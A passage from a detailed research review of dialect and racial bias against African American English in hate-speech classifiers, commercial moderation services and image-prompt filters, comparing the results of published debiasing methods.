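FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group's posts that are harmful, and PPV is precision, the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ.

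Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful in group A and 200 in group B. A classifier can equalise any two of the measures, but not all three:

| Equal measures | Group | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false negatives | A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 2.2% | 20% | 80% |
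| | B | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 5.0% | 20% | 80% |
| False positives and false negatives | A | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 5.0% | 20% | 64% |
| | B | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 5.0% | 20% | 80% |
| False positives and precision | A | 72 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 2.0% | 28% | 80% |
| | B | 64 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 2.0% | 68% | 80% |

Each choice has a drawback. If precision and false negative rates are equal, harmless posts from group B are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those from group A. If error rates are equal, a flag is less reliable on a post from group A than on one from group B. The last option leaves up most of group B's harmful posts, which may be bad for other members of group B if they are the targets.

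*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for programs that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The result doesn't apply when prediction is perfect or when the groups have the same rate of positive cases, which here means harmful posts. If Sap and colleagues are right that dialects are equally toxic, the conflict disappears and equal error rates are mathematically possible. If the sceptic is right, a site has to decide which inequality to accept.

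Annotators labelled a much larger share of AAE tweets offensive in the Davidson 2017 dataset. A sceptic could also argue from the equation that, given this difference, a higher false positive rate for AAE would be unsurprising even if every label were correct. But the tweets were collected by searching for offensive words, so the share doesn't show how AAE speakers usually write and can't justify a higher error rate on their everyday tweets.

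The mistakes still cause harm even if the gap has a mathematical explanation. Chouldechova shows that when a high score brings a harsher penalty, innocent people in the group with more false positives receive harsher penalties on average. Removing a friendly message penalizes someone who did nothing wrong, whatever other speakers of the dialect post.

### A dataset that could settle the dispute

Harris and colleagues point out a lack of posts by Black people who use AAE with reliable hate speech labels. A dataset that could settle the dispute would need authors who report their own race and dialect, annotators from the same communities, and posts not selected by keyword. It would also need a comparison group of white authors, sampled and labelled in the same way.

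The survey behind Sap and colleagues' comparison by race already links millions of tweets to authors who reported their own race. A team could label a random sample of tweets from its African American and white authors, though it would still need to ask whether those authors speak AAE. People who join surveys may not represent everyone on Twitter, but researchers would no longer have to guess their race from their words.

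The sample would have to be large because abuse is rare. If 1% of tweets are abusive, 20,000 tweets from each group would include about 200 abusive ones. With enough different authors, a sample of this size could distinguish an abuse rate of 1.0% from one of 1.3%. It would give precise estimates of false positive rates, but estimates of false negative rates would be accurate only to within five or six percentage points.

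Annotators should record swearing, insults and attacks on groups separately, so that a difference in swearing isn't mistaken for a difference in hate. Where possible, they should also see the conversation around each tweet. A second set of annotators from outside the community could label the same tweets, which would show how many of the "offensive" labels come from misreading the dialect.

Labels from within a community could still be disputed. Chance and colleagues' Black annotators often disagreed about the n-word, so the dataset should keep every annotator's answer, not just the majority's. Harris and colleagues also point out that Black women, disabled people and LGBT people face abuse from other Black people, so the annotators should include members of these groups.

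If the new labels showed similar rates of abuse in both groups while classifiers flagged one group twice as often, the sceptic could not attribute the gap to a real difference in what the groups write. If the rates of abuse differed as much as the flags do, it would be hard to argue that the classifiers are biased. If the rates differed by less than the flags do, the comparison would show how much of the gap is error.

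## Whether changing the training removes the gap

Until such a dataset exists, developers who want a fairer classifier have to start from flawed labels. Relabelling the old datasets with annotators who know each tweet's dialect would take a lot of time and money. Several teams have instead changed how a classifier learns from the existing labels, or how a site uses its scores. The remedies that work usually reduce false positives on AAE by two to five percentage points, so most of the gap remains.

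These teams mostly measured false positives against annotators' labels, so the rates they report for AAE are probably too low.

### Adversarial training

A classifier can learn to associate AAE with abuse because its internal representation of a tweet contains information about dialect. Adversarial training is meant to remove that information. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses three connected networks. An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier predicts the label from those numbers, and an adversary predicts from the same numbers whether the tweet is in AAE. The adversary was trained on labels from Blodgett's dialect model.

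The encoder and classifier first learn from the annotators' labels in the usual way. The program then repeats two steps for ten rounds:

1. It trains the adversary to predict dialect, leaving the encoder unchanged.
2. It trains the encoder and classifier, leaving the adversary unchanged, to make the following sum as small as possible on average:

α · L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) · L(D(H(x)), 0.5)

H(x) is the encoder's list of numbers for tweet x. C(H(x)) is the classifier's prediction, y is the annotators' label, and D(H(x)) is the adversary's estimate of the probability that the tweet is AAE. L is the loss, which grows as a prediction gets further from its target. The first term penalises predictions that differ from the annotators' labels. The second is smallest when the adversary's estimate is 0.5, meaning it can't distinguish the dialects. With cross-entropy, a standard loss for such tasks,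 the second loss is 1.20 if the adversary's estimate is 0.9 and 0.69 if it is 0.5.

The constant α sets the balance between the two aims. The team chose 0.05, which gives 95% of the weight to hiding the dialect. Larger values made the classifier overfit its training data, and values near zero ruined its accuracy.

The table shows the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier wrongly flagged. The team also used 20,000 AAE-aligned tweets from Blodgett's collection and assumed they were all harmless.

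| Training data | Test tweets | Wrong label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta 2018 | AAE tweets from the same dataset | Abusive | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| | | Hateful | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| | Blodgett's AAE tweets | Abusive | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| | | Hateful | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson 2017 | AAE tweets from the same dataset | Offensive | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| | | Hate speech | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| | Blodgett's AAE tweets | Offensive | 23.7% | 24.3% |
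| | | Hate speech | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The method helped with the Founta data but not with the Davidson data, where annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets hateful or offensive. Only 49 AAE tweets in that test set were harmless, so the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. Results on Blodgett's much larger sample, which are more reliable, show no improvement either. The classifier may have been unable to tell harmless AAE tweets from offensive ones because it had so few harmless ones to learn from.

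Overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point with each dataset. Xia and colleagues don't report how much abuse the classifier missed, or its false positive rate for white-aligned English, so their results show fewer errors on AAE but not whether the gap narrowed.

Much of the information about dialect also remained. The adversary's accuracy at predicting dialect fell by no more than about ten points, and longer training sharply reduced the classifier's own accuracy. In these datasets, many of the words that reveal dialect also predict the annotators' labels, so removing information about dialect also removes information the classifier uses to predict those labels.

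### Adversarial training on matched data

In a project completed in 2020, Iftimie and Zinn tried the same method on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT (*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, 2025). They also tested gradient negation, which trains all three networks at once. It updates the adversary to reduce its errors, as usual, but reverses the corresponding updates to the encoder.

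When the training data kept the Founta dataset's own mix of labels in each dialect, neither method made much difference. The ordinary model wrongly labelled 8.9% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive. After adversarial training, the figures were 8.7% and 3.8%. The adversary's accuracy fell from 83% to below 35% in most tests, but this doesn't show that the encoder had discarded dialect information. Most of the test tweets were white-aligned, so an adversary that nearly always predicted "AAE" would score badly whatever the encoder had learned.

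They then discarded white-aligned training tweets until both dialects had the same number of tweets and the same share of each label. The gap remained, as the first row below shows, which suggests that it doesn't come only from AAE tweets having more "abusive" labels in the training data. The adversarial methods helped more once the data matched.

| Method, with matched data | Wrongly abusive: AAE | Wrongly abusive: white-aligned | Wrongly hateful: AAE | Wrongly hateful: white-aligned | Accuracy |
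|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.7% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 77.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.6% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 5.8% | 77.0% |
| Gradient negation | 8.6% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 74.9% |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap in wrong "abusive" labels between African American English (AAE) and white-aligned tweets from 5.8 points to 3.9. Gradient negation narrowed it to 2.7, partly by mislabeling more white-aligned tweets. However, wrong "hateful" labels became two to three times as common for AAE tweets, so a site that removes only hate speech would wrongly remove more of them than before.

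Neither method missed more abuse in this experiment, and both wrongly labelled fewer tweets "normal" in each dialect. When the researchers merged the four labels into two, harmful and harmless, the improvement in fairness disappeared.

### Filtering and relabelling the data

Another approach is to remove tweets that teach the classifier a misleading shortcut from the training data. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues tested several such methods in 2021 on the Founta dataset without its spam. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reprints those results beside its own.

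With ordinary training, Zhou's RoBERTa model wrongly flagged 16.8% of harmless AAE tweets. AFLite, a program that discards examples that simple models classify too easily, left the rate at 16.8%. Training on the third of the tweets that the model classified least consistently lowered it to 16.0%. Training on a random third gave 16.7%, so neither method did much better than discarding data at random. Another method kept all the data and trained the model alongside a simple one that used only each tweet's dialect, so that the main model would learn less of the association between dialect and the labels. This lowered the rate to 16.1%.

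The exception was training on the hardest third, the tweets whose labels the model had the most trouble learning. This lowered the rate to 13.7% with no loss in overall performance, while training on the easiest third raised it to 19.5%. The hardest tweets may include many harmless ones with swear words, which the classifier needs to see more of. Even the models with less dialect bias still labeled tweets by Black authors toxic more often than tweets by white authors.

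Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media*, kept every tweet but changed how much each one counts in training, to reduce the influence of phrases that are strongly correlated with one label.

Filtering and reweighting don't correct wrong labels, so Zhou and colleagues also tried relabelling. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate AAE tweets with toxic labels into white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to match, then trained a new model on the corrected data. The new model was less biased by dialect and race. Chuang and colleagues report that relabelling reduced false positives on AAE more than their own method, which reached 14.0%.

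This fits the view that wrong labels cause part of the gap, but it doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong. A translation can remove an insult along with the dialect, and then the new label is wrong. The method also treats white-aligned English as the standard for judging AAE, and it relies on a classifier that makes its own mistakes to decide what is harmless. Zhou and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. AAE speakers could check a sample of the changed labels to see how many are right.

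### Hiding words whose meaning depends on dialect

Chuang and colleagues hide some words from the classifier instead of changing the data. One network chooses which words in a tweet to keep. Two others predict toxicity from those words, and one also receives the tweet's dialect. If knowing the dialect improves the predictions, the kept words must be linked to toxicity differently in different dialects, and training penalises the first network for keeping them. After training, the predictor that uses dialect is no longer needed.

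Changing the training reduced the false positive rate on African American English (AAE) from 16.9% to 14.0%. In one example, the ordinary model flagged a harmless tweet that began "Shits crazy", while the new model ignored the swear word and did not flag it.

Overall F1 fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%, but F1 on AAE tweets fell from 95.9% to 93.1%. False positives on AAE also fell, so the model must have missed more of the AAE tweets labeled toxic. One of them threatened to beat an ex-partner. The model hid the insults, kept only the word "beat", and classified the tweet as harmless.

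The team also tried removing every word on a list of slurs, swear words and group names from both the training and test data. The false positive rate on AAE tweets rose to 18.7%, which suggests that other vocabulary can cause false positives when those words are gone. The result doesn't show that swearing is unimportant, because annotators had labelled most tweets with swear words toxic, and tweets labelled toxic can't count as false positives.

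### A second classifier for AAE

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, add a second classifier to recheck flagged AAE posts. A general BERT classifier first processes every post. If it flags one, Blodgett's model estimates the dialect, and posts with a score of at least 0.6 for AAE go to the second classifier, whose decision is final.

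The team built the second classifier by training BERT to fill in hidden words in unlabelled AAE tweets, so that it would learn the dialect, and then training it on the labelled AAE tweets from hate speech datasets. This classifier receives only posts that the first one has flagged, so it can remove flags but not add them. For AAE, this should mean fewer false positives and more missed abuse.

| Data | Harmless AAE flagged: before | After | Harmful AAE missed: before | After |
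|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017 | 30.8% | 26.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Founta 2018 | 22.9% | 18.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Four datasets, all harmful labels | 30.0% | 27.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Three datasets, hate speech only | 3.5% | 0.8% | 52.4% | 79.5% |

The first two rows are based on test sets with only about 13 harmless AAE tweets from Davidson and 17 from Founta, so each improvement amounts to less than one tweet per run on average over ten training runs. On the Davidson data, the false positive rate for other tweets also rose from 10.8% to 12.1%, although those tweets never reach the second classifier. Random differences between runs presumably caused that rise, and they could explain some of the improvement for AAE too.

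The drawback is clearest in the last row, where the general classifier would catch 476 of 1,000 hateful AAE posts and the combined system only 205. Many of the posts the combined system misses may target other AAE speakers.

Halevy and colleagues argue that missing more AAE posts labeled harmful can be a good sign, because annotators mislabeled many of them. They read 17 AAE tweets that the system had misclassified and judged that annotators had mislabeled six, including a harmless tweet about growing up poor. This gives the argument some support, but six tweets can't show that most of the additional missed posts labeled hate speech were harmless.

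Three of the other mistakes show a danger in relying on dialect scores. The tweets were toxic and probably not in AAE, but the dialect model classified them as AAE and the second classifier cleared them. Two were hostile to Black people, and one of these seems to imitate AAE to mock a Black minister. Racists could imitate AAE in the same way to avoid being flagged.

The system also made little difference to the flagging gap. On the four combined datasets, AAE tweets were 2.85 times as likely as others to be flagged before the change and 2.78 times as likely after it.

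The team compared the system with MinDiff, a Google training method that penalizes a classifier when its scores for two groups are distributed differently. On the four combined datasets, MinDiff reduced the average F1 from .89 to .23, with large differences between runs.

### Learning dialect and offensiveness together

Adversarial training is meant to make a model ignore dialect. In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) instead train the model to recognise it. They expect a model that can recognise AAE to be less likely to misclassify it as hostile.

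The training data were about 45,000 online posts. Annotators had labelled each post for whether it was offensive, whether the offence was intentional, whether it was lewd, whether it targeted a group, and whether its author belonged to that group. The posts had no dialect labels, so a separate program trained on Blodgett's tweets added them. A single encoder then learned all the tasks in turn, with a small separate network for each. Once trained, the system needs only the text of a post to judge whether it is offensive.

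| Labels learned | Harmless AAE flagged | Other harmless posts flagged | Gap | Offensive AAE missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 37.2% | 19.0% | 18.2 points | 8.2% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% | 16.1 points | 6.2% |
| All five, without dialect | 33.1% | 18.1% | 15.0 points | 6.6% |
| All five and dialect | 35.3% | 18.9% | 16.4 points | 6.5% |

Unlike the second classifier, this method reduced both kinds of error on AAE. But the version that did best on false positives still wrongly flagged a third of harmless AAE posts. That version wasn't trained to recognise dialect, and adding dialect to its training widened the gap. The results therefore support asking annotators several specific questions about each post more than they support teaching a model to recognise AAE.

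The program that produced the dialect labels also made mistakes. In a test with equal numbers of AAE and other tweets, it found only 74% of the AAE ones. Spliethöver and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes, and any misreading of AAE by annotators, could affect their fairness results.

### Thresholds, calibration and human review

A site could also leave the classifier alone and set a higher threshold for flagging AAE, chosen so that harmless posts in AAE and standard English are equally likely to be flagged. Moving a single threshold for both dialects isn't enough, because in Ghimire's test the model flagged AAE more often than standard English at every threshold except the two extremes.

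How much abuse a higher threshold would miss depends on how well the scores separate abusive AAE from harmless AAE. A threshold high enough to let through the friendly AAE greeting that Perspective scored at 90% would also let through every abusive AAE post with the same score or lower.

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested separate thresholds on comments from news sites. The test grouped comments by the people they mention, such as Muslims or women, and not by who wrote them, so the results are only indirect evidence about dialect. The classifier's error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments mentioning white people than on comments mentioning no group. Separate thresholds reduced this gap to 19.7 points but increased the gap for comments mentioning Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2 points.

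They failed because many of the mistakes had scores far from the threshold. "His skin is white like the Clintons", which annotators considered harmless, scored .91. Raising the threshold above .91 would have let through a lot of real abuse.

Scores can also mean different things for different groups. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the comments it scores at .8 are toxic. Surana's classifier was off by 1.3 points on average across all comments, but by 8.7 points on those mentioning white people. A common repair called temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, which moves every score away from .5 or every score toward it. No score crosses .5, so this can't remove any false positives at that threshold. In this test, the best number was 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

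The remaining option is to have people review the posts the classifier is least confident about. When the classifier kept only the 70% of decisions it assigned the highest confidence, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But its error rate on comments mentioning white people stayed at 14% or more no matter how many comments went to reviewers, again because it assigned high confidence to its mistakes.

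The same could easily happen with dialect. A harmless AAE sentence with a score of 95% doesn't look uncertain, so no human would review it. A site could send all flagged AAE posts to reviewers instead, but this would delay AAE speakers' posts more often than other people's, and reviewers who don't know the dialect may repeat the classifier's mistakes.

*When to Invoke* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test to decide which cases need a second look. It swaps the group named in a sentence, and if a language model's scores vary too much, a further prompt tells the model to make them nearly equal. This method also addresses differences between the groups mentioned in posts, not between groups of authors. A version for dialect would need to compare each post with a reliable translation into another dialect.

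### What each remedy needs and achieves

The table gives one typical result for each remedy. The teams used different data and models, so the sizes of the changes are more comparable than the starting rates.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs to know about the author | Errors before and after | Accuracy or other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Founta data (Xia and colleagues) | How the model represents a tweet | Estimated dialect, in training only | AAE false positives: 20.9% to 17.7% | Accuracy: 81.2% to 80.3% |
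| Adversarial training, matched data (Iftimie and Zinn) | The representation and the mix of training tweets | Estimated dialect, in training only | Wrongly abusive: AAE 10.7% to 8.6%, white-aligned 4.9% to 4.7% | Accuracy: 77.7% to 77.0%; more wrong "hateful" labels |
| Training on the hardest third (Zhou and colleagues) | Which tweets the model learns from | Nothing | AAE false positives: 16.8% to 13.7% | F1: 92.3% to 92.6% |
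| Relabelling by translation (Zhou and colleagues) | The labels | Estimated dialect, in training only | AAE false positives: 16.8% to under 14.0% | Depends on accurate translations |
| Hiding words (Chuang and colleagues) | Which words the classifier uses | Estimated dialect, in training only | AAE false positives: 16.9% to 14.0% | F1: 91.7% to 91.0% |
| Second classifier, four datasets (Halevy and colleagues) | Who decides about flagged AAE posts | Estimated dialect of every flagged post | False positives: AAE 30.0% to 27.7%, others 4.6% to 5.2% | Accuracy: 91.5% to 91.4% |
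| Learning dialect as well (Spliethöver and colleagues) | The tasks the model learns | Estimated dialect, in training only | False positives: AAE 37.2% to 35.4%, others 19.0% to 19.3% | F1 unchanged at 87.5% |
| Separate thresholds (Surana) | The score needed for a flag | Nothing; uses the group mentioned | Error gap for mentions of white people: 19.9 to 19.7 points | Wider gap for mentions of Muslims |
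| Human review of uncertain posts (Surana) | Who decides about uncertain posts | Nothing | The same gap: 19.9 to 11.4 points | People review 30% of comments |

Overall accuracy hardly changes in most rows, but a classifier can still get much worse on one group's posts. With the second classifier, accuracy on the hate speech data fell only from 94.3% to 94.2%, while the share of hateful AAE posts it missed rose by 27 percentage points.

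Most of the remedies need dialect estimates only for the training tweets, but a second classifier or a separate threshold for AAE would need an estimate for each new post. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that detecting someone's dialect can amount to guessing their race.

### Whether the gains carry over to other data

A remedy that works only on the dataset it was developed with is of little use to a website. The best sign that the gains can carry over comes from Xia and colleagues, who trained a classifier on Founta's tweets and achieved the drop from 16.4% to 14.3% on Blodgett's. The test used 20,000 tweets, so a difference of that size is unlikely to come from the choice of tweets. However, both datasets came from Twitter, and the same dialect model identified the AAE in each.

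The training data seem to matter as much as the method. *Differential Tweetment* (2021) used several datasets to test adversarial training and a way of resampling the training tweets. Bias against AAE fell in many cases, but the effects on bias and accuracy varied widely between datasets. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. When Halevy and colleagues combined four datasets, the ordinary BERT classifier wrongly flagged 30.0% of harmless AAE tweets, compared with 22.9% with Founta's data alone.

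Moving a classifier to another site can cause bigger problems than dialect bias. Surana's classifier without any fairness method had an AUC of .94 on news comments but only .56, barely better than guessing, on social media posts. Part of the drop may come from a change in definitions, since the first dataset counts anything toxic and the second only hate speech. But a site that moderates social media with a classifier trained on news comments would face the same mismatch, and would need to check the classifier on its own users' posts before choosing a remedy.

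## How language models and commercial services treat dialect

A site that moderates with a large language model gives it a written policy, a post and sometimes the conversation around it, and asks whether the post breaks a rule. The model returns a label and, on request, a reason. The site can change what counts as hate speech by editing the policy instead of hiring annotators and retraining a classifier.

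### Moderating from a written policy

This could help AAE speakers. A policy can include the explanation Sap and colleagues gave annotators, that "-ass" often just adds emphasis, and the replies to a post may show that its target took an insult as a joke. Developers also train language models on far more text than any hate speech dataset contains, so that text probably includes many harmless sentences with "finna" and habitual "be". *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes this use of context and intent as their main advantage over older classifiers, which often miss sarcasm and cultural references.

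But AAE is scarce in the training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found it in only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. One reason is that developers clean these datasets with automatic quality and toxicity filters, which disproportionately remove AAE, so the mistakes of older classifiers affect what newer models learn. A model can still learn something about the dialect, because even 0.007% of a billion documents is 70,000, nearly three times the number of tweets in the Davidson 2017 dataset.

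After this first stage, developers usually train a model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Mire and colleagues tested reward models on AAE in 2025. Haq and Saldías report that they were 4% less accurate with AAE texts on average and often scored them lower. This is evidence that preference training can teach a model to avoid writing AAE, but not that the model will classify AAE as hateful, since a reward model rates the quality of an answer and not whether a post breaks a rule.

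Preference training may also make models too cautious. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5, both trained this way, labelled too many posts abusive, while two models trained only to follow instructions labelled too few. All four models are now old. Labelling too many posts abusive produces more false positives for everyone, but the study doesn't show whether AAE speakers would receive a disproportionate share of them.

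A written policy also doesn't stop a model from reacting to individual words. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared how a blocklist of sexual words and three guardrails, which are language models that check text against a list of harm categories, judged sentences from the web. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two guardrails agreed with the blocklist at about .50 and the third at .25. Two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged sentences they read, although the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

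The guardrails also had identity-term bias. Among sentences that at least one cruder filter had flagged, one guardrail flagged 68.3% of those mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. The study grouped sentences by whom they mention, so it can't show how guardrails treat dialect.

### An audit of five commercial services

Many sites send their posts to another company's moderation service. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five such services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four datasets of posts that people or programs had labelled as hateful or not. The table gives results for two of them, HateXplain and ToxiGen. HateXplain contains short posts in which the hate is mostly explicit. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written sentences that express hate implicitly, through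 stereotypes rather than slurs.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
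| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

All five services missed about a third or more of the implicit hate. The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI may be a misprint, because half the sentences were hateful and its reported accuracy of 70.3% would imply that it missed about 54%. With explicit hate, the main problem was false positives. Every service flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain.

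To find out why, the team hid the words of misclassified posts from each service and measured how the score changed. Words such as "gay" and "jews" often pushed harmless posts over the threshold. Two of the researchers then sorted 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives by apparent cause:

| Apparent cause | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
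| False positives: reclaimed slurs | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| False positives: dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| False negatives: implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |

Counter-speech is speech that answers hate, often by repeating its words. The paper concludes that the services over-flag reclaimed slurs, but these counts support that for only three of them. The zero counts for Google and Perspective don't show that those two avoid the problem, because the sample may have contained few reclaimed slurs, and the researchers attributed another 23% of Perspective's false positives to slurs in general.

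The dialect row gives dialect's share of each service's mistakes, not the share of AAE posts that the service wrongly flagged. If a dataset contained only ten harmless AAE posts, a service could flag all ten and dialect would still account for a tiny share of its mistakes. The audit did not compare AAE with standard English, and its group comparisons concern the people a post mentions, not the person who wrote it. It therefore gives examples of dialect errors but does not estimate the difference in error rates between the two dialects.

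Perspective was still running in early December 2026, a few weeks before its planned closure. Hartmann and colleagues note that it handled 500 million requests a day in 2021 and that its users included the *New York Times*. Sites that depend on it will need a replacement, and the audit doesn't show which of the other four services would make the fewest mistakes on AAE.

### Toxicity judgements across dialects

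*Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, an early test of language models on dialect, took ToxiGen sentences that people had rated for toxicity and converted them into 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. For English, a program applied grammatical rules to produce ten dialect versions of each sentence. Three small models, with 3.8 billion to about 12 billion parameters, then rated every version from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (extremely toxic).

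The study measured consistency between dialects by comparing accuracy. If a model agrees with the human ratings on 50% of standard sentences and 46% of dialect sentences, its consistency is 100% − 4% = 96%. Consistency averaged 96.2% across all languages, and the three models scored between 96.1% and 97.8% for English. Agreement with the human ratings was much lower, at 49.2%.

A model can score high on this consistency measure and still treat dialects differently. Suppose it correctly rates 50 of 100 standard sentences and 50 of their dialect versions, but a different 50. Its accuracy is the same for both, so its consistency is 100%, even though the change of dialect altered the result for every sentence. A model could also flag more harmless sentences in dialect but catch equally many additional toxic ones, which would leave its accuracy unchanged. The study is therefore stronger evidence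 that these models rated toxicity poorly than that they treated dialects fairly.

In November 2025, Ghimire instead measured average scores from toxic-bert, an older trained classifier that serves mainly as a baseline here because it is not a large language model. Its mean toxicity score was .279 for 10,000 AAE tweets and .148 for 10,000 tweets in standard English. The median AAE tweet scored only about .05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must have produced most of the difference, which would fit the view that a limited set of words causes many of the flags. The scores for "identity hate" differed by a factor of nearly nine, but both were low (.046 and .005).

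The most direct evidence about large language models is still the 2026 experiment with 20 pairs of messages, in which 18 of 19 models rated AAE as more toxic.

### Filters for image prompts

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) used many more pairs to test the filters that check users' written requests to image generators before or during image generation. GPT-5.4 translated each of the study's 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless standard English prompts into five dialects: AAE, Chicano English, and the English of Singapore, India and Jamaica.

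Three of the filters analyze only the text. NSFW-T is a small classifier related to BERT. LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts. The third is OpenAI's moderation service, the only one of the three that Hartmann and colleagues also audited.

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged: standard | AAE | Harmful prompts caught: standard | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
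| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts about twice as often when they were in AAE. It also caught more harmful prompts in AAE, much as if its threshold had been lowered for that dialect alone. LatentGuard behaved similarly. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as over-flagging harmful AAE prompts. The term is odd because harmful prompts should be flagged, but the unequal treatment is real. OpenAI's service instead missed more harmful prompts when they were in AAE.

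The OpenAI result doesn't show that its service is safe for harmless AAE posts. The harmless prompts described everyday scenes, and the service flagged only about five of the 2,400 in standard English and two in AAE, too few to reveal a gap between the dialects. Friendly tweets that contain swearing or reclaimed slurs would be a much harder test.

The largest difference for AAE came from PromptGuard, which attaches a hidden safety instruction to each prompt, rather than blocking it, to make the picture less likely to be harmful. The team counted a harmless prompt as over-censored if this made the picture match the original request noticeably less well. By this measure, PromptGuard over-censored 20.2% of standard prompts and 43.6% of AAE prompts, a difference of 23.4 percentage points. The team cautions that changes in style or layout, or a drop in image quality, can also worsen the match,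 so some of these pictures may not have lost any content.

To test whether the filters were simply reacting to unfamiliar text, the team added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by a separate model. The errors raised NSFW-T's false positive rate by 0.03 points on average, compared with 16.8 points for AAE. For example, a prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored .05 in standard English, .04 with typing errors and .92 in AAE.

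That example also shows a weakness of the method. GPT-5.4 added slang when it had the boy doing "a sick jump trick and stuff", and it changed "exhausted" in another prompt to "tired as hell". Part of the difference may come from slang or mild swearing rather than the dialect's grammar. The team had another model translate every prompt back into standard English and found almost no change in toxicity or meaning, but translating back would tend to remove the added slang. No native speakers checked the prompts.

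Results for other dialects differed. NSFW-T flagged 43.8% of harmless prompts in Chicano English but only 8.0% in Jamaican English, about half the rate for standard English. It flagged Indian English at almost the same rate as standard English. OpenAI's service caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian, and its detection rate fell less between standard and Egyptian Arabic. A filter that treats AAE fairly may therefore still work poorly for speakers of another dialect.

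The training data seems to cause the gap, at least for NSFW-T. When the team retrained the same kind of model on equal amounts of each dialect, the gap disappeared, though only on test prompts from the same machine-translated collection.

### What models associate with the people who write AAE

Several studies have examined what a language model infers about the writer of a post rather than whether the post is toxic. In the best-known study, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) took tweets with the same meaning in AAE and standard English, placed each in a sentence such as "A person who says this is…", and measured how likely the model was to continue with particular adjectives.

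*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that most of the models linked AAE to more negative adjectives than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The same models gave more favourable descriptions when the prompt named the person's race. Larger models were no better, and training on human feedback widened the difference between responses to named race and responses to dialect alone.

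This matters for moderation because a model could do well on a test that asks about "Black people" and still associate AAE with negative traits. Those associations don't necessarily cause moderation errors, since a model might associate AAE with laziness and still correctly label a tweet about lunch as harmless. Hofmann and colleagues' results make dialect errors in moderation more plausible, but the study did not measure them.

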